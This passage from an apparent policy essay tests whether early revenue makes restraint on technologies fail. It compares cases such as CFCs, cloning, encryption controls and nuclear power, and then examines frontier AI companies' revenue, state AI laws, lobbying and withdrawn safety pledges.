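If early revenue makes restraint less likely to hold, people should evade a ban on something that pays them immediately, as China's cryptocurrency miners did. But mining is also easy to hide and move, which could also explain the evasion. People evaded American export controls to share the encryption program PGP, which was free. Early revenue gives people a reason to evade a ban, but the ease of evasion matters at least as much.

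The claim also predicts that restrictions will be repealed under pressure, and the encryption controls are the stronger example. They loosened step by step, mostly through changes to technical rules, as the businesses that depended on encryption grew. The United States retreated from restricting cryptocurrency suddenly, after an election, when the industry had been earning money for more than a decade. The failure of the Clarity Act shows that a rich, well-organised industry can still lose a widely publicised vote.

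Libra is the exception to the claim that restraint fails when a technology can earn revenue early. Facebook was rich and could expect revenue soon, but Libra never launched. A defender of the universal versions of the claim could reply that only Facebook's stablecoin was given up, and that other companies supplied much the same thing. That is a fair answer about the technology, but it does not explain how regulators stopped a company that had so much to gain.

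The most likely explanation for Libra's failure is that Facebook needed permission before it could sell anything. Bitcoin miners needed only machines and electricity, and American software companies already had customers when they asked for looser export rules. Libra had no users to complain when regulators delayed it, and its partners had more to lose from offending those regulators than from leaving. Tether had users and revenue before Congress wrote rules for stablecoins, and those rules allowed the business to continue.

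## Larger collections and the cases compared

Libra and bitcoin mining in China both offered early revenue, but regulators stopped Libra and only displaced the miners. A single comparison like this can't show how often early revenue and failed restraint go together. Counting cases is better, but there are few to count, and several are hard to classify.

### Eight cases side by side

In the table below, revenue counts as late if the first substantial sales came more than about five years after the technology worked, or if there have been no sales. Libra and embryo screening for IQ are left out because products closely related to each stayed on sale throughout.

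| Case | Technically possible | First substantial revenue | Value the seller can capture | Good substitute | Strong control point | Moral objection | Restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Monkeys in 2018, never shown in people | None (late) | Most | No | Yes: funders and ethics boards | Strong | Yes |
| Embryo editing | 2018 | None (late) | Most | Yes: embryo testing | Yes: the drug regulator | Strong | Yes |
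| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1982 (late) | Most | No | Yes: the main research funder | Moderate | No |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | None (late) | Little | No | Yes: research funders | Moderate | Yes |
| Supersonic flight over the US | 1969 | 1976, on ocean routes (late) | Most | Yes: ordinary jets | Yes: the aviation regulator | Weak | Yes |
| CFCs | 1920s | 1930s (early) | Most | Yes | Yes: a few large producers | Moderate | Yes |
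| Exports of strong encryption | 1976 | 1970s, small until the 1990s (early) | Part | No | No: software is easy to copy | Weak | No |
| Bitcoin mining in China | 2009 | By 2011 (early) | Most | No | No: miners can hide or move | Weak | No |

Restraint held in four of the five late cases and one of the three early ones, or 80% against 33%. Chance could easily produce a difference this large. If timing made no difference, the five successes would be equally likely to fall on any five of the eight cases, which gives 56 possible combinations. Fifteen of them put four successes in the late group, and one puts all five there. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap at least this large in favor of the late cases in 16 of 56 draws, or about 29% of the time (a one-sided Fisher's exact test).

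Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. With five late cases and three early ones, it can be that low only if every case fits the claim, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. A single exception in either group pushes the figure above 5%. Three times as many cases in the same proportions would lower it to about 3%, but only if the cases were independent, and the same few governments and regulators appear repeatedly.

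A small sample can also miss a real effect, so the test does not show that timing is irrelevant. But these eight cases should not change anyone's opinion much. Even if the claim had predicted exactly the observed rates, 80% and 33%, these outcomes would be only 2.4 times as likely under it as under a theory in which timing has no effect. Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely should end up no more than about 71% confident in the claim.

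### Entries that could be different

Gain-of-function research counts as a success in the table because very few laboratories do experiments like those on ferrets. But the work resumed after both early pauses, so it could reasonably count as a failure.

Supersonic flight is classed as a late case because Concorde carried no paying passengers until seven years after its first flight. However, when American officials proposed the ban, airlines already held options on the aircraft and expected to fly it within a few years. Supersonic flight therefore belongs with the early cases if judged by what people expected at the time.

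The classification of recombinant DNA is doubtful for a similar reason, but changing it would strengthen the support for the claim. The first insulin sales came nine years after the key experiments, but investors were backing Genentech within three.

The restriction on exporting strong encryption counts as a failure because the government eventually abandoned it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) dates its end to 1996, when arms-export rules stopped covering commercial encryption, though other licensing rules blocked exports of strong products until 2000. By either date the restriction had lasted about two decades, which many people would call a success.

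| Change to the table | Held, late revenue | Held, early revenue | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 29% |
| Gain-of-function research failed | 3 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| Supersonic flight had early revenue | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Both of these changes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | No gap |
| Encryption controls held | 4 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 64% |
| Recombinant DNA had early revenue | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7% |

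Changing the coding of gain-of-function research and supersonic flight removes the gap, while changing recombinant DNA alone makes it almost significant. Anyone who chose the codings after seeing the results could get nearly any answer. One could also exclude human cloning, since nobody has shown that it works in people, and the chance figure would then rise to 37%.

### Maas's list and AI Impacts' studies

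A larger collection of cases would help, and Maas has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well its lessons transfer to advanced AI. He calls the list preliminary and says many cases need much more investigation.

Chance would be a minor problem with 160 well-documented cases, but the cases differ too much to count together. Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog includes the flying shuttle, which nobody seems to have thought of for some five thousand years before it reached weavers in 1733. English investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years. Only the firearms case is restraint in the sense of a decision about risks or moral objections, and even that decision may have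 been more about keeping power.

Governments also ran or funded nearly all the projects that Maas lists as deliberately abandoned. The United States abandoned a project that had put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals, and a Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. Most of the 31 to 38 states that pursued or considered nuclear weapons dropped the idea. Time to commercial revenue hardly applies to projects like these, because nobody planned to sell anything to the public.

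AI Impacts has studied fewer cases in more depth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a series by Jeffrey Heninger, covers nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* summarises the value that people gave up:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
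| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

These are rough estimates. For American nuclear power, Heninger starts from a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, of which construction makes up about 80%, or $120. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American cost. At Korean prices, construction would cost $30 and the total would fall to $60, roughly level with natural gas and, on Heninger's reading of several estimates, about $20 below coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity, 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion and prevent about 20,000 deaths from air pollution each year. If nuclear replaced gas instead, the direct saving would be close to nothing.

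Nuclear power is also a useful case because countries made different choices about the same product. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy closed all four of its plants by 1990, after a referendum prompted by the Chernobyl disaster, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Germany ended nuclear generation in 2023. According to AI Impacts, closing half of the German plants raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year, while avoiding about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

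Time to revenue can't explain the difference between France and Italy, since utilities in both countries could sell nuclear electricity as soon as a plant opened. The availability of substitutes explains only part of it. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis because it had no oil, but Italy also imported most of its fuel. Politics seems to have mattered more, as the French government adopted its programme without a public or parliamentary debate, while Italians voted on nuclear power.

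### Who could have collected the money

Rick Korzekwa's AI Impacts essay, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, draws lessons from the three studies. He considers the main weakness of the evidence to be uncertainty about how much of the value any one actor could have captured. The total benefits were enormous, but it is unclear whether any actor was giving up closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. For instance, cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, but a utility cannot charge them for it.

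The two figures are far apart for geoengineering. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost $1–10 billion a year and could prevent most of the damage from climate change, but AI Impacts puts the net gain to a single large country at only about $10 billion a year. A coastal city could protect itself for a similar amount or less by building sea walls. An oil company might hope to protect its market by spraying, but the gain looks marginal and the company would risk a backlash.

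The benefits of geoengineering are also uncertain. A Royal Society report quoted in CleanTechnica's *Royal Society Report Geoengineering Is a Really Bad Idea* (2025) found robust evidence that coordinated deployment could lower global temperatures, but significant uncertainty about how much cooling a given effort would produce. Restraint could have held so far because the benefits are late, because they are diffuse, or because they are uncertain.

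Challenge trials should be the better test because vaccine makers had something to sell. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. Heninger estimates that trials prepared in advance could have tested the Covid-19 vaccines in two months instead of four. A study he cites put the pandemic's cost to the United States at $10–22 trillion over 25 months, so ending it two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion. The same method implies 90,000–110,000 American lives saved, but when Heninger compared deaths before and after vaccination, he got about 20,000.

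The two AI Impacts researchers disagree about what the companies lost. AI Impacts' study of the trials says Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions of dollars in extra profit by selling two months earlier. Korzekwa doubts this, because demand for vaccines was not changing that quickly. If the American government would have bought the same doses anyway, earlier approval would only have brought the payment forward. At a discount rate of 15%, receiving $10 billion of profit two months sooner is worth about $240 million. The gain would reach billions only if the faster company took sales from its rivals or otherwise sold more doses.

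Ethics boards made the final decision, whatever the companies might have gained. They must approve medical experiments on people, and in the United States researchers can't appeal a refusal. Like drug regulators, the boards have more to fear from a disastrous trial than from a delayed vaccine. They also had no share in the revenue, so its timing gave them no reason to hurry.

### Moratoriums that ended and moratoriums that stayed

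*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) divides moratoriums into those that authorities soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. The first group contains the pauses in recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research, and a partial American moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. The second contains the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty made permanent in 1963, and the bans on human cloning and germline editing. Barnett also describes Germany's 2011 pause in nuclear power, which was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out.

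Barnett's classification gives the claim some support. Genetic screening was already on sale and recombinant DNA had attracted investors, while nobody was earning money from cloned or edited babies. But gain-of-function research resumed despite having no commercial revenue, and German reactors were earning substantial revenue when the government decided to close them. Four of the seven moratoriums also appear in the table of eight cases, so the classification adds less new evidence than it seems to.

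Classifications like this go out of date. In 2023, gain-of-function research was a fair example of a short moratorium, but the United States has since banned federal funding for the most dangerous experiments. The nuclear test moratorium would have looked like a failure in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere. It later succeeded partly because the 1963 treaty let countries test underground instead.

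### Whether any ban has survived profitability

In an online discussion of technologies banned before anyone used them, one participant listed mining in Antarctica, nuclear weapons on the seabed and in orbit, and lasers designed to blind soldiers. A sceptic replied that each example probably lacked a means, a motive or an opportunity, and asked how many of the bans had held once the technology became extremely viable or profitable.

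Blinding lasers were the best answer anyone gave, since manufacturers had apparently developed and begun selling them before governments agreed on a ban in 1995. Another participant was unimpressed, arguing that shooting people is easier and more effective. The same person also said that nuclear missiles in orbit are worse than missiles on submarines, and that governments banned orbital missiles only because generals did not want them.

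CFCs are a stronger counterexample to the sceptic's view than any weapon, because producers were selling more than $2 billion of them a year when governments agreed to restrict them. Italian nuclear power is a smaller counterexample. Buyers had a substitute in both cases, as armies did for blinding lasers, so none of these examples is a lasting ban on a highly profitable technology that had no substitute.

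### Which cases people remember

According to its project page, AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing, then chose promising examples. A collection assembled this way will contain many cases of restraint even if restraint is rare.

Selection can also create a false link between the timing of revenue and whether restraint holds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people try to restrain 100 technologies with late revenue and 100 with early revenue, and succeed with half of each. Historians remember 20 of the 50 successes in each group. They remember 40 of the 50 early-revenue failures, because those products are now in wide use, but only 10 of the 50 late-revenue failures, which stayed in laboratories. Among the remembered cases, restraint held for 20 of 30 late-revenue technologies (67%) and 20 of 60 early-revenue ones (33%), even though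 timing had no effect.

The bias could also hide a real effect. If historians remembered only five of the late-revenue successes, because the technologies never reached anyone, the late group would also show a success rate of 33%.

Research on software provides better evidence of what public records miss. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, searched a public database of 2,109 incidents involving AI and algorithms and found 91 in which a developer abandoned an AI system. They also surveyed practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned and five that they thought should have been abandoned.

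| Reason recorded | Public cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Technical difficulties in development | 23 | 14 |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 | 9 |

Developers had abandoned 85% of the publicly recorded systems after deployment, whereas many of the surveyed projects stopped much earlier. The survey is very small, and an incident database tends to collect scandals, as Chappidi and Singh acknowledge. But the contrast is large enough to suggest that public collections overrepresent moral objections and leave out projects that stopped quietly for lack of money. The present-value argument predicts such quiet endings when revenue would come late, so the famous cases may be a poor place to look for the effect of late revenue.

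### Technologies that may never have worked

Some apparent restraint may only be a correct judgement that a technology wasn't useful. Grace lists biological and perhaps chemical weapons among the valuable technologies that people have held back from, but adds that these weapons may not be useful. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, gives reasons to suspect that supporters oversold abandoned weapons. Managers exaggerate to win funding, the armed services compete with one another, and the American military has a "can-do" culture that encourages faith in technical solutions. A weapon's projected value is therefore a poor measure of what a government gave up by abandoning it.

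Maas warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a state would have raced to build any weapon it thought could work. Project Excalibur, an American plan for missile defence in space, shows how hard it is to tell whether a state would have done so. Maas lists it among projects the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. AI Impacts lists it separately from the technologies that people resisted for the sake of others, and has not investigated it.

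The table of eight has the same problem, because biological obstacles may be the main reason human cloning appears there as a case of restraint. A technology that doesn't work will always look like successful restraint with late revenue, so including such cases makes the revenue claim look stronger than it is.

### When restraint causes the poor returns

Nuclear power is the best example of restraint making a technology less profitable. New technologies usually get cheaper as people build more of them. In the early years of nuclear power, as Korzekwa describes, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. If that fraction were 20%, three doublings would cut the cost by almost half (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

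From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new nuclear plants and made it harder to experiment with designs, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. American reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those started in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. High costs then gave utilities a commercial reason not to order more reactors.

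People once expected nuclear power to become a much larger business in the United States than it did. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission predicted that reactors would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000, according to a footnote in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. Their actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Someone who looked only at today's prices might miss that earlier expectation and conclude that restraint was easy because there was little money in nuclear power.

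Nuclear power therefore supports the revenue claim if it is judged by today's costs, since its returns are poor and restraint held. It counts against the claim if it is judged by the 1973 forecast, because restraint held even though large, early revenue was expected. Adding it to the eight cases lowers the chance figure from 29% to 23% using today's costs, but raises it to 40% using the 1973 forecast. The 1973 forecast is the better guide because it came before most of the damage from regulation, though regulation may not account for the whole rise in costs.

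Research can suffer in the same way. Opponents of outdoor geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown them to be safe, which can't be done without experiments. Scientists published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. But two attempts at outdoor experiments since 2010 came to nothing, so the benefits remain unproven and investors have little reason to take an interest.

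### Revenue timing against the other predictors

The first table also allows a rough comparison of the rival explanations, using the same calculation as before but dividing the cases by a different feature each time.

| Feature that should help restraint | Held where present | Held where absent | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong control point | 5 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 11% |
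| Good substitute | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 18% |
| Late revenue | 4 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 29% |
| Strong moral objection | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 36% |
| Little capture of value | 1 of 1 | 4 of 7 | 63% |

Control points rank first, but the order could easily change. Licensing did restrain software companies for two decades, so encryption could count as having a strong control point, which would raise the first figure to 38%. Hindsight also makes both control points and substitutes look stronger. A regulator that succeeded looks powerful, and a substitute looks good once everybody has switched to it, but electronics firms did not know they could do without CFC-113 until they had to.

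Value capture is a poor predictor mainly because it hardly varies among the eight cases. It may explain a great deal in AI Impacts' three studies, but restraint held to some degree in all of them, so they cannot show what happens when a seller can capture all the value.

The role of moral norms is even harder to judge. Korzekwa thinks social attitudes strongly influence which technologies people pursue, and the contrast between France and Italy fits that view better than it fits an explanation based on revenue. But it is easy to infer strong norms from restraint having held, so a fair test would need opinion surveys from before the decision.

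The two cases missing from the table help separate timing from control, since both offered early revenue. Regulators could block Libra, and it never launched. Nobody in the United States had the power to stop embryo screening for IQ, and restraint failed after about five years. With these two added, restraint held in six of the seven cases with a strong control point and none of the three without one, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. The corresponding figure for late revenue changes only slightly, from 29% to 26%.

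That 3% is weaker evidence than it looks, because testing five unrelated predictors gives about a one in six chance of at least one result that good by luck. Moving encryption to the other group would also raise that figure to 13%. Still, control points are probably a better guide than the date of the first sale. Late revenue often makes control easier, as it did when only public funders paid for gain-of-function research, so some of its apparent effect may work through control points. The best case for separating the two explanations would be a product with early revenue, a strong control point and no substitute. Libra comes closest, but it was one company's version of a product that others kept selling.

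## AI revenue and the record of restraint so far

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its developers have usually started charging for each new model within months, so it counts as a technology with early revenue under the five-year rule in the table of eight cases. However, the two leading developers both lost money in the third quarter of 2026, and investors value them mainly for what they might earn years from now.

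### From model to paid product

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that writes text, in May 2020 and was charging software developers for it by October. Later products went on sale within a year of first being described.

| Product | First shown publicly | First sales | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | October 2020 | 5 months |
| GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant | June 2021 | June 2022 | 12 months |
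| DALL-E 2, an image generator | April 2022 | July 2022 | 3 months |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | February 2023 | 2 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | March 2023 | None |

A company can sell an AI model over the internet as soon as it has enough computers to run it, and in the United States it needs no regulator's permission. Cloned babies, edited embryos and Facebook's Libra each lacked at least one of these advantages.

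Substantial sales took longer. OpenAI reportedly took in less than $30 million in 2022 and about $3.7 billion in 2024, so the wait was roughly three years from GPT-3 and about seven from the company's founding in December 2015. For much of that time OpenAI had almost nothing to sell, but its research continued with money from donors and then Microsoft.

Nobody has yet built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, so it has earned no revenue. But developers trying to build it can sell every weaker model they make along the way. AI therefore has plenty of the intermediate profits that Matthijs Maas thought make a technology harder to abandon.

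### Revenue, profits and valuations

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival, in 2021. Its revenue overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
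| Operating loss | $10.9 billion, after adjustments | $0.6 billion |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion, in a funding round | $1.5 trillion, at its stock market listing |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are not quite comparable. If a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. OpenAI's annualised revenue, a projection of recent sales over a full year, was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Applying the same ratio to OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would raise it to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

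Anthropic's revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. OpenAI's annualised revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026 (PYMNTS 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*) and rose to about $50 billion by the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, 20% below what the company had hoped for, and OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round (Landymore 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

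Anthropic's profits depend heavily on what one counts. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Without the donations and stock-based pay, its operating margin was 15%. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, attributes most of that to an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The notes gained value as investors valued the company more highly, which increased the reported loss.

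Because of that optimism, investors value Anthropic at far more than its current sales. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and that it was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 4 December the shares stood about 45% above their offer price. That implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion.

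At a discount rate of 10%, a company worth $2.2 trillion would have to earn a profit of $220 billion a year forever, starting immediately. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to only $68 billion a year. If the profits started in ten years, they would have to be about $570 billion a year. Profits that grow over time could start lower, but on any reasonable assumptions most of the value lies well in the future. AI is therefore earning revenue early, but the payoff that attracts much of its capital is late and uncertain.

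A six-month pause on training new models would leave existing models on sale, so a firm might lose little revenue if its rivals paused too. But even if no customer left, delaying all of Anthropic's future profits by six months would reduce their present value by nearly 5%. Shareholders would lose about $100 billion, which is more than the company's revenue for a year.

Spending commitments add to the pressure. By November, Anthropic had agreed to purchases and leases worth about $895 billion, mostly for computing, of which $70 billion falls due within twelve months (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). That is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. In September, when the total was $518 billion, the company could not cancel most of it (Dina 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). A firm that paused could use the computers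 to serve more customers, but its sales would still have to keep growing. DuPont had far less at stake when it gave up CFCs, which brought in about 2% of its revenue.

Anthropic's shareholders have less power to insist on growth than most companies' shareholders. The company must by law balance their financial interests against a public benefit, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. This arrangement would let the company give up revenue for safety, but it does not require the directors to do so, and the company would still have to pay for computing.

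### Calls for a pause and a ban

The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company in July.

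The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind that letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed. Nobody sells superintelligence, so the simplest form of the revenue claim implies that developers should have found this ban easier to accept than the 2023 pause. No leading developer has accepted it. One reason may be that a ban would reduce the future profits behind the companies' valuations, even if it didn't affect current sales.

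Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a similar idea into a bill in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that is already in use. If so, the bill threatens current as well as future revenue, and its sponsors can expect much stronger opposition. Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Neither version has become law.

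Adding frontier AI to the eight earlier cases as an early-revenue failure would lower the chance figure for late revenue from 29% to 17%. But people proposed the revenue claim largely to explain why restraint on AI looks so difficult, so AI's record is not an independent test of it. The details of how restraint on AI has failed or held are more useful.

### What the state laws require

American states have passed laws on frontier AI while AI companies were earning billions of dollars, but none of the three main laws limits how capable a model can be.

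| Measure | What it would stop | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Training beyond GPT-4 for six months | Nothing; voluntary | No leading laboratory agreed |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Nothing; voluntary | No leading laboratory agreed |
| 2026 federal bill | Superintelligence and its precursors | A pause in advanced development | Not passed |
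| California's SB 53 | No development | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No development | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No development | Similar disclosures, and independent audits every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

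The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) sets out the main disclosure rules, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits.

Earlier versions of the California and New York laws were stricter. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature approved a similar rule in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December after legislators agreed to remove the rule and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which averaged about $184 million a day.

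In both states the legislature was willing to restrict releases, but the governor was not. Both governors also heard arguments unrelated to revenue, and Newsom himself objected that SB 1047 judged models by their size instead of how people used them. Still, the change from a restriction to a disclosure rule before the bill became law is what one would expect if early revenue weakens restraint through lobbying.

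Colorado is a milder example. In 2024 it passed a law requiring risk assessments for AI that helps make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Legislators later postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

Revenue also gave regulators a way to choose which developers to cover. New York's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that covers the few companies able to train frontier models and exempts students and start-ups. This fits Edward Parson's pattern, in which controls come once an activity is large, better than it fits the idea that early revenue prevents them. California's law could also occasionally restrain development, because a large developer must follow the safety framework it publishes, although the company writes that framework and can revise it.

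### Lobbying, elections and a 99–1 vote

AI companies have organised politically and quickly. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to its disclosures. In 2025 investors and executives founded Leading the Future, a political group modelled on crypto's Fairshake, to oppose state AI laws and support candidates who prefer lighter national rules. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it raised about $125 million that year. OpenAI now takes in nearly that much revenue in a day, so by Mancur Olson's reasoning the industry could afford to spend far more.

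AI companies disagree about regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer with the most revenue, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. Anthropic may believe the rules are needed, or it may expect them to burden its rivals more than itself, which would make it partly a bootlegger in Bruce Yandle's sense. White counted AI and crypto among the losers of the 2026 midterms.

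Congress gave the AI industry its clearest defeat in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House had approved the ban, and the US Chamber of Commerce supported it. *AI Regulation and Federalism* (Gundani, 2025) lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn initially supported the ban but decided that it might weaken protections for children and performers. Her state, Tennessee, had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

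The vote shows that a rich industry can lose badly on a question that attracts attention, as Olson expected. It is weaker evidence of support for restraining AI development, because senators were voting to let states make rules. The laws that opponents most wanted to protect covered privacy, children and voice cloning, and few of those would cost a frontier developer much.

The industry then got more from the executive branch than from Congress, as the encryption companies had. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order did not stop Illinois from passing its audit law seven months later. Ortutay reports that before Anthropic's listing, some investors worried about a crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress in 2027. They bought the shares anyway, at a price above the range the company had first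 proposed.

### Safety commitments under competition

Companies have weakened several of their own promises. In February 2025, Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance after nearly seven years. That April, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

Anthropic's change was the most significant. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, according to TIME. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told the magazine that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The promise had lasted about two and a half years, and the company never had to stop training because of it.

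Competition explains these changes at least as well as revenue does. A laboratory with no sales might still abandon a promise for fear of falling behind, as governments have in arms races. But the two explanations are hard to separate here, because a developer that falls behind also loses customers and investors. OpenAI broke a purely commercial promise in the same period. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" before ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By August the ads were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year. A company may be under more pressure to find new revenue when it is losing money than when it is profitable.

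Anthropic's remaining policy may soon be tested. According to Rijo, Anthropic said in its amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules. If those rules delay a profitable model and Anthropic obeys them, that will be stronger evidence against the revenue claim than a promise made when the company had little to sell.

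### Models that developers held back

Developers have sometimes withheld models they could have released. OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2 in February 2019 because it feared people would use the full one to produce misleading text. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 had no commercial version, so OpenAI lost almost no revenue by waiting.

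In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude but kept it private, partly to avoid starting a race, according to a 2024 profile in TIME. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. Nobody knows how much of OpenAI's success Anthropic would have had if it had released Claude first, but the delay may have been very expensive. It also achieved little, since the race started anyway. In embryo screening for IQ, too, one company's restraint lasted only until another company chose differently.

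In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their own systems first, because the model was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. This is the best example of a developer holding back a product with customers waiting, though several things reduced the cost. The selected organisations could pay for access, and Anthropic had other models to sell. Its revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that began that month. It was also short of computing capacity later in the year, so it might have struggled to offer a large new model to the public anyway. Anthropic has since put newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on general sale. The restriction looks like a delay of some months, which may have been long enough for the software repairs.

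In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to end a contract worth up to $200 million and to stop its suppliers from using Claude. The contract was worth about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time, but losing the department's suppliers as customers could have cost the company much more. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately and said it contained similar limits.

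These decisions show that companies sometimes turn down early revenue. Each lasted months or depended on a single company, and in most cases a competitor offered something close to what the company was withholding.

### Government systems that officials cancelled

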